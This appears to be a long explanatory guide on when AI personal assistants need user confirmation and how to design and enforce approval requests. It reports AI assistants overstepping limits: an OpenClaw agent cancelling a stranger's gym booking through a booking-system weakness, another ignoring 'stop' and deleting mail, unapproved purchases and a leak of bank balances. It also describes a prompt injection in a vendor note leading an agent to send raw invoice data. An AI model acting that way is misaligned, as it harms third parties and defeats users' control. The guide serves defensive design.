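Microsoft describes a finer method, in which software labels data by confidentiality and lets it go only to destinations that match the label. The software asks a person when, for example, an action might reveal information to someone who did not already have access. Under such a policy, the assistant could reply to the user's sister without asking if the reply repeated only what she wrote in her own email, but it would need approval to send the same text to a stranger.

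Sentinel cannot determine what the user meant. When Muse sent land buyers the message "$1", its owner had already allowed it to follow up without approval, and a check on where messages go probably would not have stopped those messages. Users also have to take much of Sentinel's reliability on trust. According to UncoverAlpha, Meta offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. This reward encourages outsiders to look for weaknesses but does not measure how often attacks succeed.

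### How the Grok Bot leak could have been prevented

A Grok Bot sent Shane Mac's bank balances to his company's Slack because it confused similarly named chat groups. No attacker was reported. Mint reports that he had used the product since August without trouble, and that the Bot told him afterwards it had chosen the "wrong audience for personal cash."

A sender list would not have prevented this leak, which came from an ambiguous instruction rather than an outsider. The Rule of Two might not have helped either, because an agent that reads private data and posts messages but takes in nothing from strangers has only two of the three properties. Meta states that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and this leak involved both.

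| Limit | Would it have stopped the leak? | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only connection | No, the bank connection was already read-only | The assistant can't pay or reply through that account |
| Messages only to the user | Yes, if it also covers messages to other agents | The user has to pass on anything meant for someone else |
| Separate assistants | Yes, if the home assistant can't reach work accounts or the work assistant | A second setup, and neither assistant sees the whole calendar |
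| Checkpoint on outgoing traffic | Only if it blocks the post or asks, and the user notices the channel's name | Some approval requests, and reliance on the maker's rules |

Mac's best choice would have been to let "Personal CFO" write only to him. A finance agent that reports to its owner doesn't need to write to anyone else, so he would have lost almost nothing. The limit would also have to cover messages to the other Bots, or "Personal CFO" could pass the balances to "Chief of Staff", which was connected to Slack.

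Separate assistants protect more information, but they can cause scheduling clashes. The work assistant might accept a meeting at the time of a dentist appointment that only the home assistant knows about. The user can avoid most such clashes by sharing only busy times between the assistants, without appointment titles or notes. The two assistants need separate accounts and separate stored data, since different names alone did not protect Mac.

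### People who make calls for Muse

Some tasks require a phone call, which may involve a person the user did not choose. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, cites a Reuters report from September 2026 that Meta was testing a "human concierge" for Muse. When Muse can't complete a call to a business, it can hand the request to a trained contractor, who makes the call. Meta enabled the feature for half of its employees. One of them had reported that an insurance company kept hanging up once it recognized an AI caller.

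A Meta vice president put the contractors' success rate in tests at 95 to 98 percent and said that calls by AI alone succeeded less often. These are internal figures from a company testing its own product, but an insurer would plausibly rather talk to a person.

Using a contractor reduces the user's privacy, because the contractor may need personal details to do the task. To change an insurance policy, for example, they may need the policy number, the user's date of birth and the reason for the change. Employees worried that Muse would pass on more than that, and one wrote that Meta was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary information to the contractors. Another reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call to an internet provider. A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive, that the test would help Meta add safety and privacy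 protections, and that a public release would come with proper disclosures.

Other companies have used people in this way. In 2019 Google said that about a quarter of the calls made by Duplex, its phone-booking system, began with a human caller. Of the calls that began with the AI, 15 percent needed a person to step in, so people took part in roughly 36 percent of all calls. Perplexity, whose shopping agent bought products for users, acknowledged "occasional support" from people but did not disclose how often they intervened or what they could see.

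A user who approves "call the insurer" may not realize that a contractor will make the call and receive the details. The contractor is a separate recipient, so the assistant should ask before handing over a call and show exactly what it will pass on. A restaurant booking usually needs only a name, a time and the number of guests. If the call needs a policy number or medical details, the user may prefer to make it themselves, even if that means waiting on hold.

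## Deciding which actions need confirmation

An assistant that obeys only its user and can send only to approved places can still email the wrong approved address, order the wrong thing from a trusted shop or delete the user's own files. Confirmation can catch such mistakes, but confirming all 60 of the example user's daily actions would take half an hour. The user therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of action need confirmation.

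### Five outcomes and four tests

The choice is wider than asking or not asking. Each kind of action can have one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely | The assistant goes ahead, and the user need not hear about it | Opening an email, checking the calendar |
| Act and report | The assistant goes ahead, and the user can see the change afterwards | Saving a draft, moving an entry in a private calendar |
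| Ask first | The assistant waits for a yes | Sending a message, paying, deleting |
| Act only while the user watches | The assistant works while the user follows on screen, and stops if they leave | Buying from an unfamiliar website |
| Never act | The user does it personally, or nobody does | Changing a password, altering a stranger's booking |

Four tests help to decide which actions need confirmation: whether the user can undo the action, whether it affects other people, what it could cost, and whether it is clear what the user wants.

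Letting the assistant take reversible actions without asking saves the most questions, because the user can ignore these actions unless something goes wrong. An action counts as reversible only if the user will notice it in time and can undo it without anyone's help. If the assistant moves a dentist appointment to the wrong day in the user's calendar, the user can move it back, but if the assistant has also told the dentist, another patient may have the old slot by the time the user finds out.

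Actions that affect other people need more care because those people never agreed to put up with the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant sends a tactless email, the user can't fully undo the harm by apologizing.

An action can lead to fees, obligations or lost privacy, in addition to the price of a purchase. According to Mint, Annica Benning faced a no-show fee for a New York restaurant reservation she didn't want, though the restaurant agreed not to charge it when Instinct asked.

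How clear it is what the user wants depends more on the request than on the action. A user who says "order the same coffee as last month" leaves the assistant little to decide, while one who says "find me a better coffee" hasn't asked it to buy anything.

A user can sort each kind of action in this order:

1. If the user has no right to approve it, or would always want to do it personally, the assistant never does it.
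2. If it only reads, the assistant acts freely. Web requests that could carry private data out still need the limits on channels.
3. If the user can undo it, nobody else is affected and it costs nothing, the assistant acts and reports.
4. If it fails any of those three tests, the assistant asks first.
5. If the important details appear only along the way, so that a yes at the start would mean little, the assistant works while the user watches.

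When a request is unclear, the assistant may need to ask first, even for actions it would normally take and then report. It should ask if redoing the work would take longer than answering the question. A bad two-line draft takes seconds to replace, so the assistant can guess what the user wants, but it should check before rearranging a month of appointments. It should also get the user's confirmation for any kind of action the user has not categorized.

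### How OpenAI drew the lines for Operator

Operator was an early OpenAI agent that used websites much as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. Its successor is no longer available either, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. But OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is still useful because it gives test results and the reasoning behind the rules.

OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by how badly they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. This led to three tiers of protection. Operator asked for confirmation before actions that affected the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. On sites where a mistake could do more harm, including email services, it worked in "watch mode" and paused when the user became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks, such as bank transactions and share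 purchases.

Before adding these protections, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts similar to those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and the user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, the model emailed the wrong recipient, got an item wrong in a food order, set the wrong date for a medication reminder and twice removed email labels in bulk.

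The email and the food order are obvious candidates for confirmation. The labels and the reminder are harder to judge because changes to them look like the small private edits that a user would normally allow without confirmation. A user can easily restore one label, but few could remember which of 300 messages had it. A reminder is also easy to correct, unless the user has already relied on it and missed a dose. The assistant should therefore ask before changing many items at once or editing a reminder that someone's health depends on.

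OpenAI trained Operator to request confirmation before risky actions, so each request depended on the model recognizing that an action was risky. In a test of 607 tasks from 20 risky categories, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI reported that a later version reached 94% and asked about every financial transaction in the test. If an assistant had 8 such actions a day and missed 8% of them, it would carry out four or five a week without asking. The test tasks were not a sample of anyone's ordinary week, so the actual number may differ. Most of these actions would do no harm, since a missing question matters only when the action is also wrong, but a user who believes the assistant always asks would not expect so many.

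OpenAI also says that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. This is so close to the 92% that OpenAI seems to assume users spot nearly every mistake when asked to confirm, which is optimistic.

### What current products ask about

Users can write Custom Rules for a dot that cover three of the five outcomes: act freely, ask first and never act. OpenAI supplies built-in rules for when to act and when to ask. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

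An example OpenAI gave at the launch shows why it is better to sort actions than whole tasks. According to Engadget, a tester's dot found that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared an invoice and sent it once the user had approved. Finding the missing invoice required only reading, which a dot can do freely. The draft was easy to discard, so the dot didn't need to ask before writing it. Only sending the invoice needed approval, and by then the user had a draft to review. If the user had put all "invoicing" under "ask first", the dot could not have found the problem unprompted.

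Press accounts differ on whether a dot can change a password. Business Standard reported that it can with explicit consent, while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* says users must always do it themselves. The stricter rule is better because a wrong password change can lock users out of the account they would need to repair the damage.

For apps connected to ChatGPT, including those a dot uses, OpenAI says an action may need additional review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending invitations, editing files, changing sharing settings and making purchases. With "Allow read actions", the example user would answer 20 requests a day. "Allow low-risk actions" should bring that closer to 8, though perhaps not all the way, because creating and editing files may still need review. The software may also deny a sensitive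 action without asking, so the assistant hasn't necessarily acted when the user sees no request.

Muse users can exempt some messages from approval. James Frakes, for example, let the assistant follow up with land buyers who hadn't replied but told it to flag offers and negotiations. Whatever caused the "$1" messages that followed, his rule was fragile because it relied on the assistant to judge correctly whether each message was a follow-up or an offer. Requiring approval for every message to a buyer would have removed the need for that judgment, but Frakes would have had to approve every routine follow-up.

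Agents that operate a screen have also differed in when they ask for confirmation. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that Anthropic's Claude Computer Use paused before accepting terms of service, while OpenAI's Operator also paused before creating an account or sharing the user's location. All of these steps belong under "ask first" because they commit the user to something or give away information. They are easy to overlook because they feel like part of filling in a form.

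### Store credit, a gym waiting list and an unsubscribe button

Instinct bought a swimsuit with Benning's store credit without sending her the approval link it uses for card payments. That purchase fails three of the four tests. Mint reports that she couldn't cancel the order and was left hoping the shop would accept a return. The purchase also used up her credit, and she had asked only to see some options. A rule for purchases should cover everything that spends the user's money or commits them to spend it later, including gift cards, loyalty points, reservations with a no-show fee and free trials that turn into subscriptions.

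The gym case also began with an unclear request, but the person harmed was a stranger. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the case, and other outlets repeated its account. Andrew, a Melbourne man whose employer sells AI products to businesses, was trying out OpenClaw with a Claude model and asked it to book a popular morning class. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the assistant found a weakness in the booking software and booked him months further ahead than the gym allowed.

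Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the assistant could move him up. It sent a cancellation for the person in first place. The booking software accepted the request without checking who was canceling, and Andrew moved up to third, according to Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack*. (IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* says he took first place, but removing one person ahead of him would move him up only one place.) When Andrew asked the assistant to reverse the cancellation, it replied, "Bad news, I can't add them back," according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. The other member would have had to rejoin at the back of the list.

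The assistant told Andrew what it had done, but this was little use because nobody could reverse the cancellation. The assistant could have prevented it by asking Andrew to confirm and saying plainly that another member would lose their place. But confirmation is the wrong rule here, because Andrew had no right to give away someone else's place. The assistant should never change another person's bookings, accounts or files unless that person has given it access. It should also never get around a limit that a business has set, such as how far ahead members can book. Andrew was warned that it might do this when it reported its first booking, and he should have stopped it then.

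Few people would think to write a rule about strangers' gym reservations, which is a good reason to require confirmation for any kind of action the user has not categorized. Requiring confirmation only for emails and payments would not have stopped the cancellation.

Nicole Nguyen's test of dots, which she describes in Hindustan Times, went better. She asked for help canceling a handful of subscriptions but said she would press the unsubscribe button herself. The dot opened the right pages and messaged her when they were ready. After she clicked, it completed the cancellations.

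Her wish was clear, and the assistant could have just asked, "Cancel this subscription?" But keeping the last click for herself also let her check the actual page, including the account name and any conditions, instead of relying on the assistant's description. The extra time per subscription makes sense for a few cancellations, but would be tiresome for 6 messages a day. The arrangement also relied on the dot following an instruction, and one success doesn't show that it always will. A Custom Rule that requires approval for cancellations would add a second safeguard.

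### Watching the assistant work

Users can also watch every step instead of only making the last click themselves. Tang and colleagues tested whether this is safer on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. They built 16 sites in the style of popular shopping, social media and video services, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart.

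Six agents first ran on the sites without supervision. Some noticed a problem and carried on anyway. Claude 3.7 saw a duplicate item in the cart and still went to the checkout. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed that a data-sharing box was already ticked and left it ticked. Operator did best, avoiding the manipulation on 11 sites and stopping to ask on the other five.

The researchers then had 22 people do eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator. In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping ahead. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

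Tang and colleagues say that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but in their detailed figures, supervisors did better in only 10 tasks and worse in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without the agent. Some of the largest differences and both declines appear below.

| Manipulation | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising |
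|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Extra item in the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100% | 91% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by roughly nine points. The two declines therefore mean little, but the gains for pre-ticked boxes and confusing questions are large enough to take seriously.

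It is less clear how much of the gain came from watching. On those two sites, Operator had stopped to ask when it worked alone, so its questions may explain part of the improvement. The study couldn't separate the two effects because it had no group that answered Operator's questions without watching the rest of its work. Participants also avoided some manipulations by ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms, but this left the errand undone.

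Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected. One accepted its choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and decided the bags might be too small. Eight participants described switching between Operator's written plan and the moving screen, often missing actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, and one of them assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

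Participants almost always checked what Operator was doing when it asked them directly, for example before it placed an order. Otherwise, they tended to let it continue. The researchers observed this but did not measure it in a separate experiment. It suggests that a few well-placed questions hold users' attention better than a continuous view of the assistant's actions.

Operator could still ask for confirmation too late. It asked before placing an order, but participants were frustrated when it had already chosen between several reasonable products on its own. One was glad to have it fill in personal details but wanted to choose the products. Another wanted to see the three best options first. OpenAI had based its confirmation rules on possible harm and ease of reversal, which don't cover choices that depend on the user's taste. An assistant can let the user choose a product and approve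 the purchase in one step by showing three products with their prices and buying the one the user picks.

The participants used fictional personal details and spent none of their own money, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. They also watched a recorded agent, which they couldn't steer. The agents date from early 2025, so their failures are weak evidence of how current models fail, but people probably still find it hard to follow two panels at once.

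Watching therefore suits short, unusual jobs, such as buying from an unfamiliar shop whose fees and conditions appear one page at a time. Operator's automatic pause was a sensible part of watch mode, because a user who has stepped away is no longer supervising. For routine work, live supervision takes too long. If each of the 20 actions that are not reads took two minutes to watch, the example user would spend 40 minutes a day on them. Answering a confirmation request for each would take 10 minutes in total.

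### Sorting the example user's 60 actions

| Group | Actions a day | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 40 | Act freely | They change nothing, and a question would tell the user little |
| Drafts and private calendar edits | 12 | Act and report | The user can undo them, and nobody else is affected |
| Messages to other people | 6 | Ask first | The user can't take them back |
| Purchases and deletions | 2 | Ask first | They cost money or may be hard to reverse |

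This leaves 8 requests a day, which take about 4 minutes to answer. The 12 drafts and edits need no answer, but the user still needs to look at them at some point, because a calendar mistake can be undone only before the time of the wrong appointment.

A few actions will move between groups. If the assistant has to ask about once a week before editing a medication reminder or relabeling hundreds of emails, the average rises from 8 requests a day to a little over 8.1. If the user watches one unfamiliar checkout a week for three minutes instead of answering a half-minute request, that adds two and a half minutes. Both changes seem worth it. Some of the 6 messages will hardly need checking, such as "See you Thursday" to the user's sister, but a new user has no record yet of how well the assistant handles them.

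The user should write the "never act" rules before connecting any accounts, even though no action falls under them on an ordinary day. With dots, the user could block password changes, share trading and changes to other people's bookings. They could require approval for messages, purchases, deletions, bulk edits, new accounts, acceptance of terms and anything the rules don't mention. The dot could then read, write drafts and edit the private calendar without asking.

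## Writing a confirmation request the user can judge

The example user now has to answer 8 confirmation requests a day. A request can prevent harm only if the user can tell from it whether the action is right, and current products depend heavily on that judgment. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June and found that four of them relied, at least sometimes, on frequent requests to the user.

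### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

Most requests describe only the next step, which can look harmless when an earlier step was not. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Then it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw invoice rows, which the user's instruction ruled out.

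They call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the proposed action with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself. An allowlist can catch that transfer but not the invoice file, because the auditor is on the list.

### Four designs for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a request matters. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four designs, with 20 people per design. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, about actions that an agent proposed in email, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the actions were legitimate and half broke the user's restrictions.

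| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well, such as the file and the recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| All of this, the user's original restriction and a log of every step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
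| The same facts as the log design, organized around what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With only a short description, people approved more than half of the harmful actions. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information, which cut harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Organizing that information cut them by another 8.3 points, but this gain is uncertain. Adjusted for factors such as the type of task, the estimated reduction is 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the organized layout may not have reduced harmful approvals at all. It did seem to save about five seconds per decision compared with the unorganized log.

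Organizing the facts made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either layout. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that passed through several intermediate versions, and that a small diagram might work better.

The fuller designs also took people longer to answer and made them warier of legitimate actions. At the measured medians, the example user's 8 daily requests would take about 2 minutes with short descriptions and about 4½ minutes with the organized layout, which is close to the half minute per answer that the example assumes. If all 8 requests were legitimate and the study's rates carried over, the user would wrongly refuse about one a day with the organized layout, or roughly one more every two days than with a short description. A wrongly refused email to a client would stay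 unsent until the user corrected the mistake.

The rates may not hold in everyday use. Participants soon learned that many of the actions were bad. Someone whose assistant usually gets things right will be less watchful, and attention also declines over many requests. The participants were unpaid volunteers working through invented cases, so their mistakes had no consequences for them. They also judged restrictions that someone else had written. A user who wrote the restriction a minute ago may not need a reminder, but one who wrote it before a long meeting probably does. Even so, the drop from 55.0% to 32.5% is large, and it makes sense that people judge better when they can see the relevant facts.

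### Four principles and three verdicts

The organized design follows four principles:

1. Repeat the user's original restriction word for word, so that the user doesn't have to rely on memory.
2. Show the exact action, including the tool, file and recipient that the software has recorded, and make the yes apply to that action alone.
3. Put the action and the earlier steps that matter together in one statement of the outcome.
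4. Link each part of that statement to the evidence for it, and show missing evidence as missing.

In the invoice example, the user reads a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user could still mistake the attachment for a summary, because a summary is also built from raw rows. A description of the file's contents would be clearer, for example "212 invoice rows with supplier names and amounts".

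The software can write such a statement only if it has kept track of where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues had it record every tool call as it ran, without using the agent's own account. When the agent makes a file from several sources, the record keeps the history of all of them, even if only a little of one ended up in the file. Before an important action, the software compares the likely outcome with the user's restrictions and reaches one of three verdicts:

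- **Allowed:** the record is complete, and the action breaks none of the restrictions.
- **Violation:** the action, taken together with earlier steps, breaks a restriction.
- **Unknown:** the record lacks something that the software needs in order to decide.

The "unknown" verdict keeps the software from treating missing evidence as proof that an action is safe. If an outside app produced a file and the software couldn't determine how, including that fact in the confirmation request gives the user a reason to open the file.

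In a separate test with 120 violations and 120 legitimate actions, the software detected 107 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms. When the software blocked both violations and unknowns, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. But when part of the record was missing, the software detected only 64% of cumulative violations. A personal assistant works through many outside services that may not report what they did, so its record will often have gaps.

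Participants in the user study saw the statement without a verdict. The researchers omitted the verdict so that both of the fuller designs would contain the same facts. As a result, the study can't show whether a plain warning would have helped more. If the software detects with high confidence that an action breaks a restriction, it should block the action or warn the user, because people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions even with the best design.

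### Commands that users can't read

More detail doesn't help if the user can't understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. The user's part in approving actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give them enough information to judge, with a few reports in both groups.

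In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex asked for permission to run a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The command would have changed only that one word. A short command can be just as hard to judge. "Run setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

These counts don't show how often a bad request leads to harm, because people mostly report the cases that went wrong, and 205 of the reports came from GitHub, a site for software developers. Faults in the model contributed to 168 reports and faults in the surrounding software to 218, so clearer requests would have prevented only some of the damage. The example still applies to personal assistants. Most people wouldn't understand "Update event 4417", but "Move your dentist appointment from Tuesday at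 10 to Thursday at 3 and notify the clinic" describes what will change.

Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the agent work on files in a holding area and then showing the user which files it changed, so the user can keep or discard the changes. A saved email draft works in much the same way. A holding area doesn't protect secrets, though, because the user can't undo the agent's reading of a password.

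### Clear requests that people still approve

People may still approve actions they didn't ask for when the request is in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request described the action in everyday words, with the data, recipient or amount involved. People who had to approve or reject every action still approved 40% of the extra ones. Another group, whose members had mostly chosen in advance to have the assistant ask, approved 67% of the extra actions they saw.

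Some of those approvals were reasonable. In the group that was asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which could do little harm. But 12 of the 34 let it read private messages and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass, though the task called for neither. No real money or messages were at stake, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at home. People in every group also felt firmly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to whether the requests are working.

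The assistant should therefore make it obvious in its request when it is proposing something extra. "You didn't ask for this. Buy a $25 lounge pass?" is easier to judge than "Buy a $25 lounge pass?" because the user doesn't have to remember whether the pass was part of the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, likewise recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The practitioners also wanted to know whether they could undo an action.

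Showing the user the full text of a message isn't enough either. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message for an everyday situation and then compare it with an agent's version. The agent's version always contained something that didn't belong, such as confidential work information in a reply to the writer's mother. Nearly half of the participants preferred it or thought both were good. If participants had sent the versions they preferred, the rate of harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7% to 38.4%. It would have reached 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's.

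The researchers pointed out the sensitive details to participants, then used the participants' ratings to define harm. Many people had therefore liked a message that they considered harmful once they noticed what was in it. Most had been looking at tone and wording. The researchers deliberately chose messages with leaks, written by models that are now old, so the study provides little evidence of how often current assistants leak information. It is still a good reason to list sensitive details separately instead of leaving the user to find them in a well-written paragraph.

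### Check marks and false confidence

A request can also be too reassuring. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web. In their first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

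The researchers later built a display that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve other people used either this display or the ordinary log to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

When people correctly rejected an answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the log. But accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display, at 77% compared with 73%. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few people, the differences in time and accuracy could both be due to chance. The evidence for false confidence is only slightly stronger.

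The researchers suspect the check marks caused this side effect. They had based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green check mark. Hossain and colleagues saw no such side effect with their organized design, which had no check marks or verdicts, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than with the log. But they didn't test what happens when the statement of the outcome is wrong, and a confidently stated mistake there could mislead people in the same way.

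A confirmation request should therefore leave out any check mark backed only by the assistant's own claim. The list of assumptions is worth keeping, because in an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants praised such a list and two used it to find errors.

### A poor and a good request for the same email

One of the example user's 6 daily messages goes to their sister Anna. The user writes, "Tell Anna which weekends I'm free in November. Just the dates, not what I'm doing." The assistant finds the dates, but it also exports the whole calendar and attaches it to the email. Anna is a permitted recipient and no attacker is involved. A poor request might look like this:

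> The assistant wants to use send_email.
> To: Anna
> Subject: November
> Attachment: november.pdf
> Allow once / Always allow / Deny

The first line names a tool, which tells the user little more than that this is an email. "Anna" could be the user's sister or a client with the same first name. The subject is accurate, but the user also needs the text, which is missing. The file name sounds like a list of dates, so the user has no reason to suspect that the file contains anything else. A hurried user could click "Always allow" and give standing permission when they meant to approve one email, and the user has no way to correct the message.

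A good request for the same email contains more:

| Line in the request | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| You asked at 9:12: "Tell Anna which weekends I'm free in November. Just the dates, not what I'm doing." | The user can compare the email with their own words, including the restriction. |
| Action: Send one email from your personal account to Anna Berg, anna.berg@mail.example. | A full name and address make a wrong recipient easier to spot. |
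| Text: "Hi Anna, I'm free on the weekends of November 7 and 21. Details attached." | The user can check the dates and the tone. |
| Attachment: november.pdf, 2 pages, with 23 calendar entries on page 1. | The contents matter more than the file name. |
| Result: Anna can read all 23 entries, including "Clinic, test results" and "Job interview". You can't take the email back. | This connects the export with the email, picks out the sensitive details and warns that the user can't undo it. |
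| Source: The assistant exported your whole November calendar at 9:14. (Show export) | The user can check the claim about the attachment. |
| Assumption: A weekend is free if neither day has an entry. | The user never said this, and a birthday reminder might have ruled out a free weekend. |
| Not checked: Page 2 is an image that the software can't read. | The user knows that they have to open this page themselves. |
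| Send / Edit / Don't send | The user can remove the attachment and still send the dates. |

The "Edit" button matters because the assistant got most of the task right. If the user could only refuse, they would have to explain the problem and wait for another request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, already lets users approve, edit or reject an action. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent stopped to ask.

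The good request is about 120 words long and takes roughly half a minute to read, but most messages need much less. "See you Thursday" has no attachment, assumption or sensitive content, so the request needs to show only the user's instruction, the recipient and the text. The software should keep the long form for messages that include files, private details or anything the user didn't ask for, because users would soon stop reading the requests if every one had nine lines.

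The software should fill in the account, recipient, attachment and source from its own record. The assistant can suggest the list of assumptions it made, since the software has no other source for them, but it may leave some out.

Users can rarely redesign the confirmation requests in a commercial product, but they can make a weak one easier to judge. They can state restrictions in the original instruction, as this user did with "just the dates", which gives them and the software something to check the action against. They can also tell the assistant to write short answers in the email itself and attach files only when asked, so that any attachment is a reason to look closer. If a request shows only a file name, they should open the file before approving. This takes longer than reading a good request, but few of the 6 daily messages are likely to have attachments.

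## Enforcing confirmation in software and stopping the assistant

Even a good confirmation request protects the user only if the assistant has to wait for the answer. Telling the assistant to ask first does not guarantee that it will wait. Summer Yue gave her OpenClaw assistant this instruction in February 2026, and it deleted her mail anyway. Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), so unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain what happened.

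### How Yue lost control of her inbox

Yue had used the assistant for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, where it worked well, before she gave it her real one. In her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Yue says the assistant lost her instruction in the process. It carried on with the cleanup and proposed a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list.

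At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the OpenClaw agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed all the processes there, according to messages in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

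The assistant later admitted that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that figure but also says the assistant deleted all of Yue's emails. That doesn't fit the screenshots, which show the assistant keeping recent mail and a list of exceptions. Archived mail stays in the account, and mail services usually keep trashed mail for some weeks, so she may have been able to recover most of it.

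Yue attributes the failure to compaction. When she asked the assistant whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But she had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the reply doesn't refute her explanation. Whether the assistant forgot the instruction or disregarded it, no software outside the model required her approval before the deletions.

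The assistant then wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before any bulk operation. A rule in a file may survive compaction, but it works only if the model follows it, and an assistant that can write to the file can also change the rule. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Ash deleted its own memory files when an impostor asked it to.

### A gate the model cannot pass

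Yue's assistant could skip asking because it already had everything it needed to delete mail. A gate takes that ability away and gives it to a separate program. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026) describes the basic design, which works like this for an email:

1. The assistant writes a proposal. It has no tool for sending mail, only one that adds a proposed email to a queue.
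2. The software stores the exact recipient, text and attachments and marks the proposal as pending. The assistant can work on something else in the meantime.
3. The user reads the stored proposal and answers on a route the assistant can't operate.
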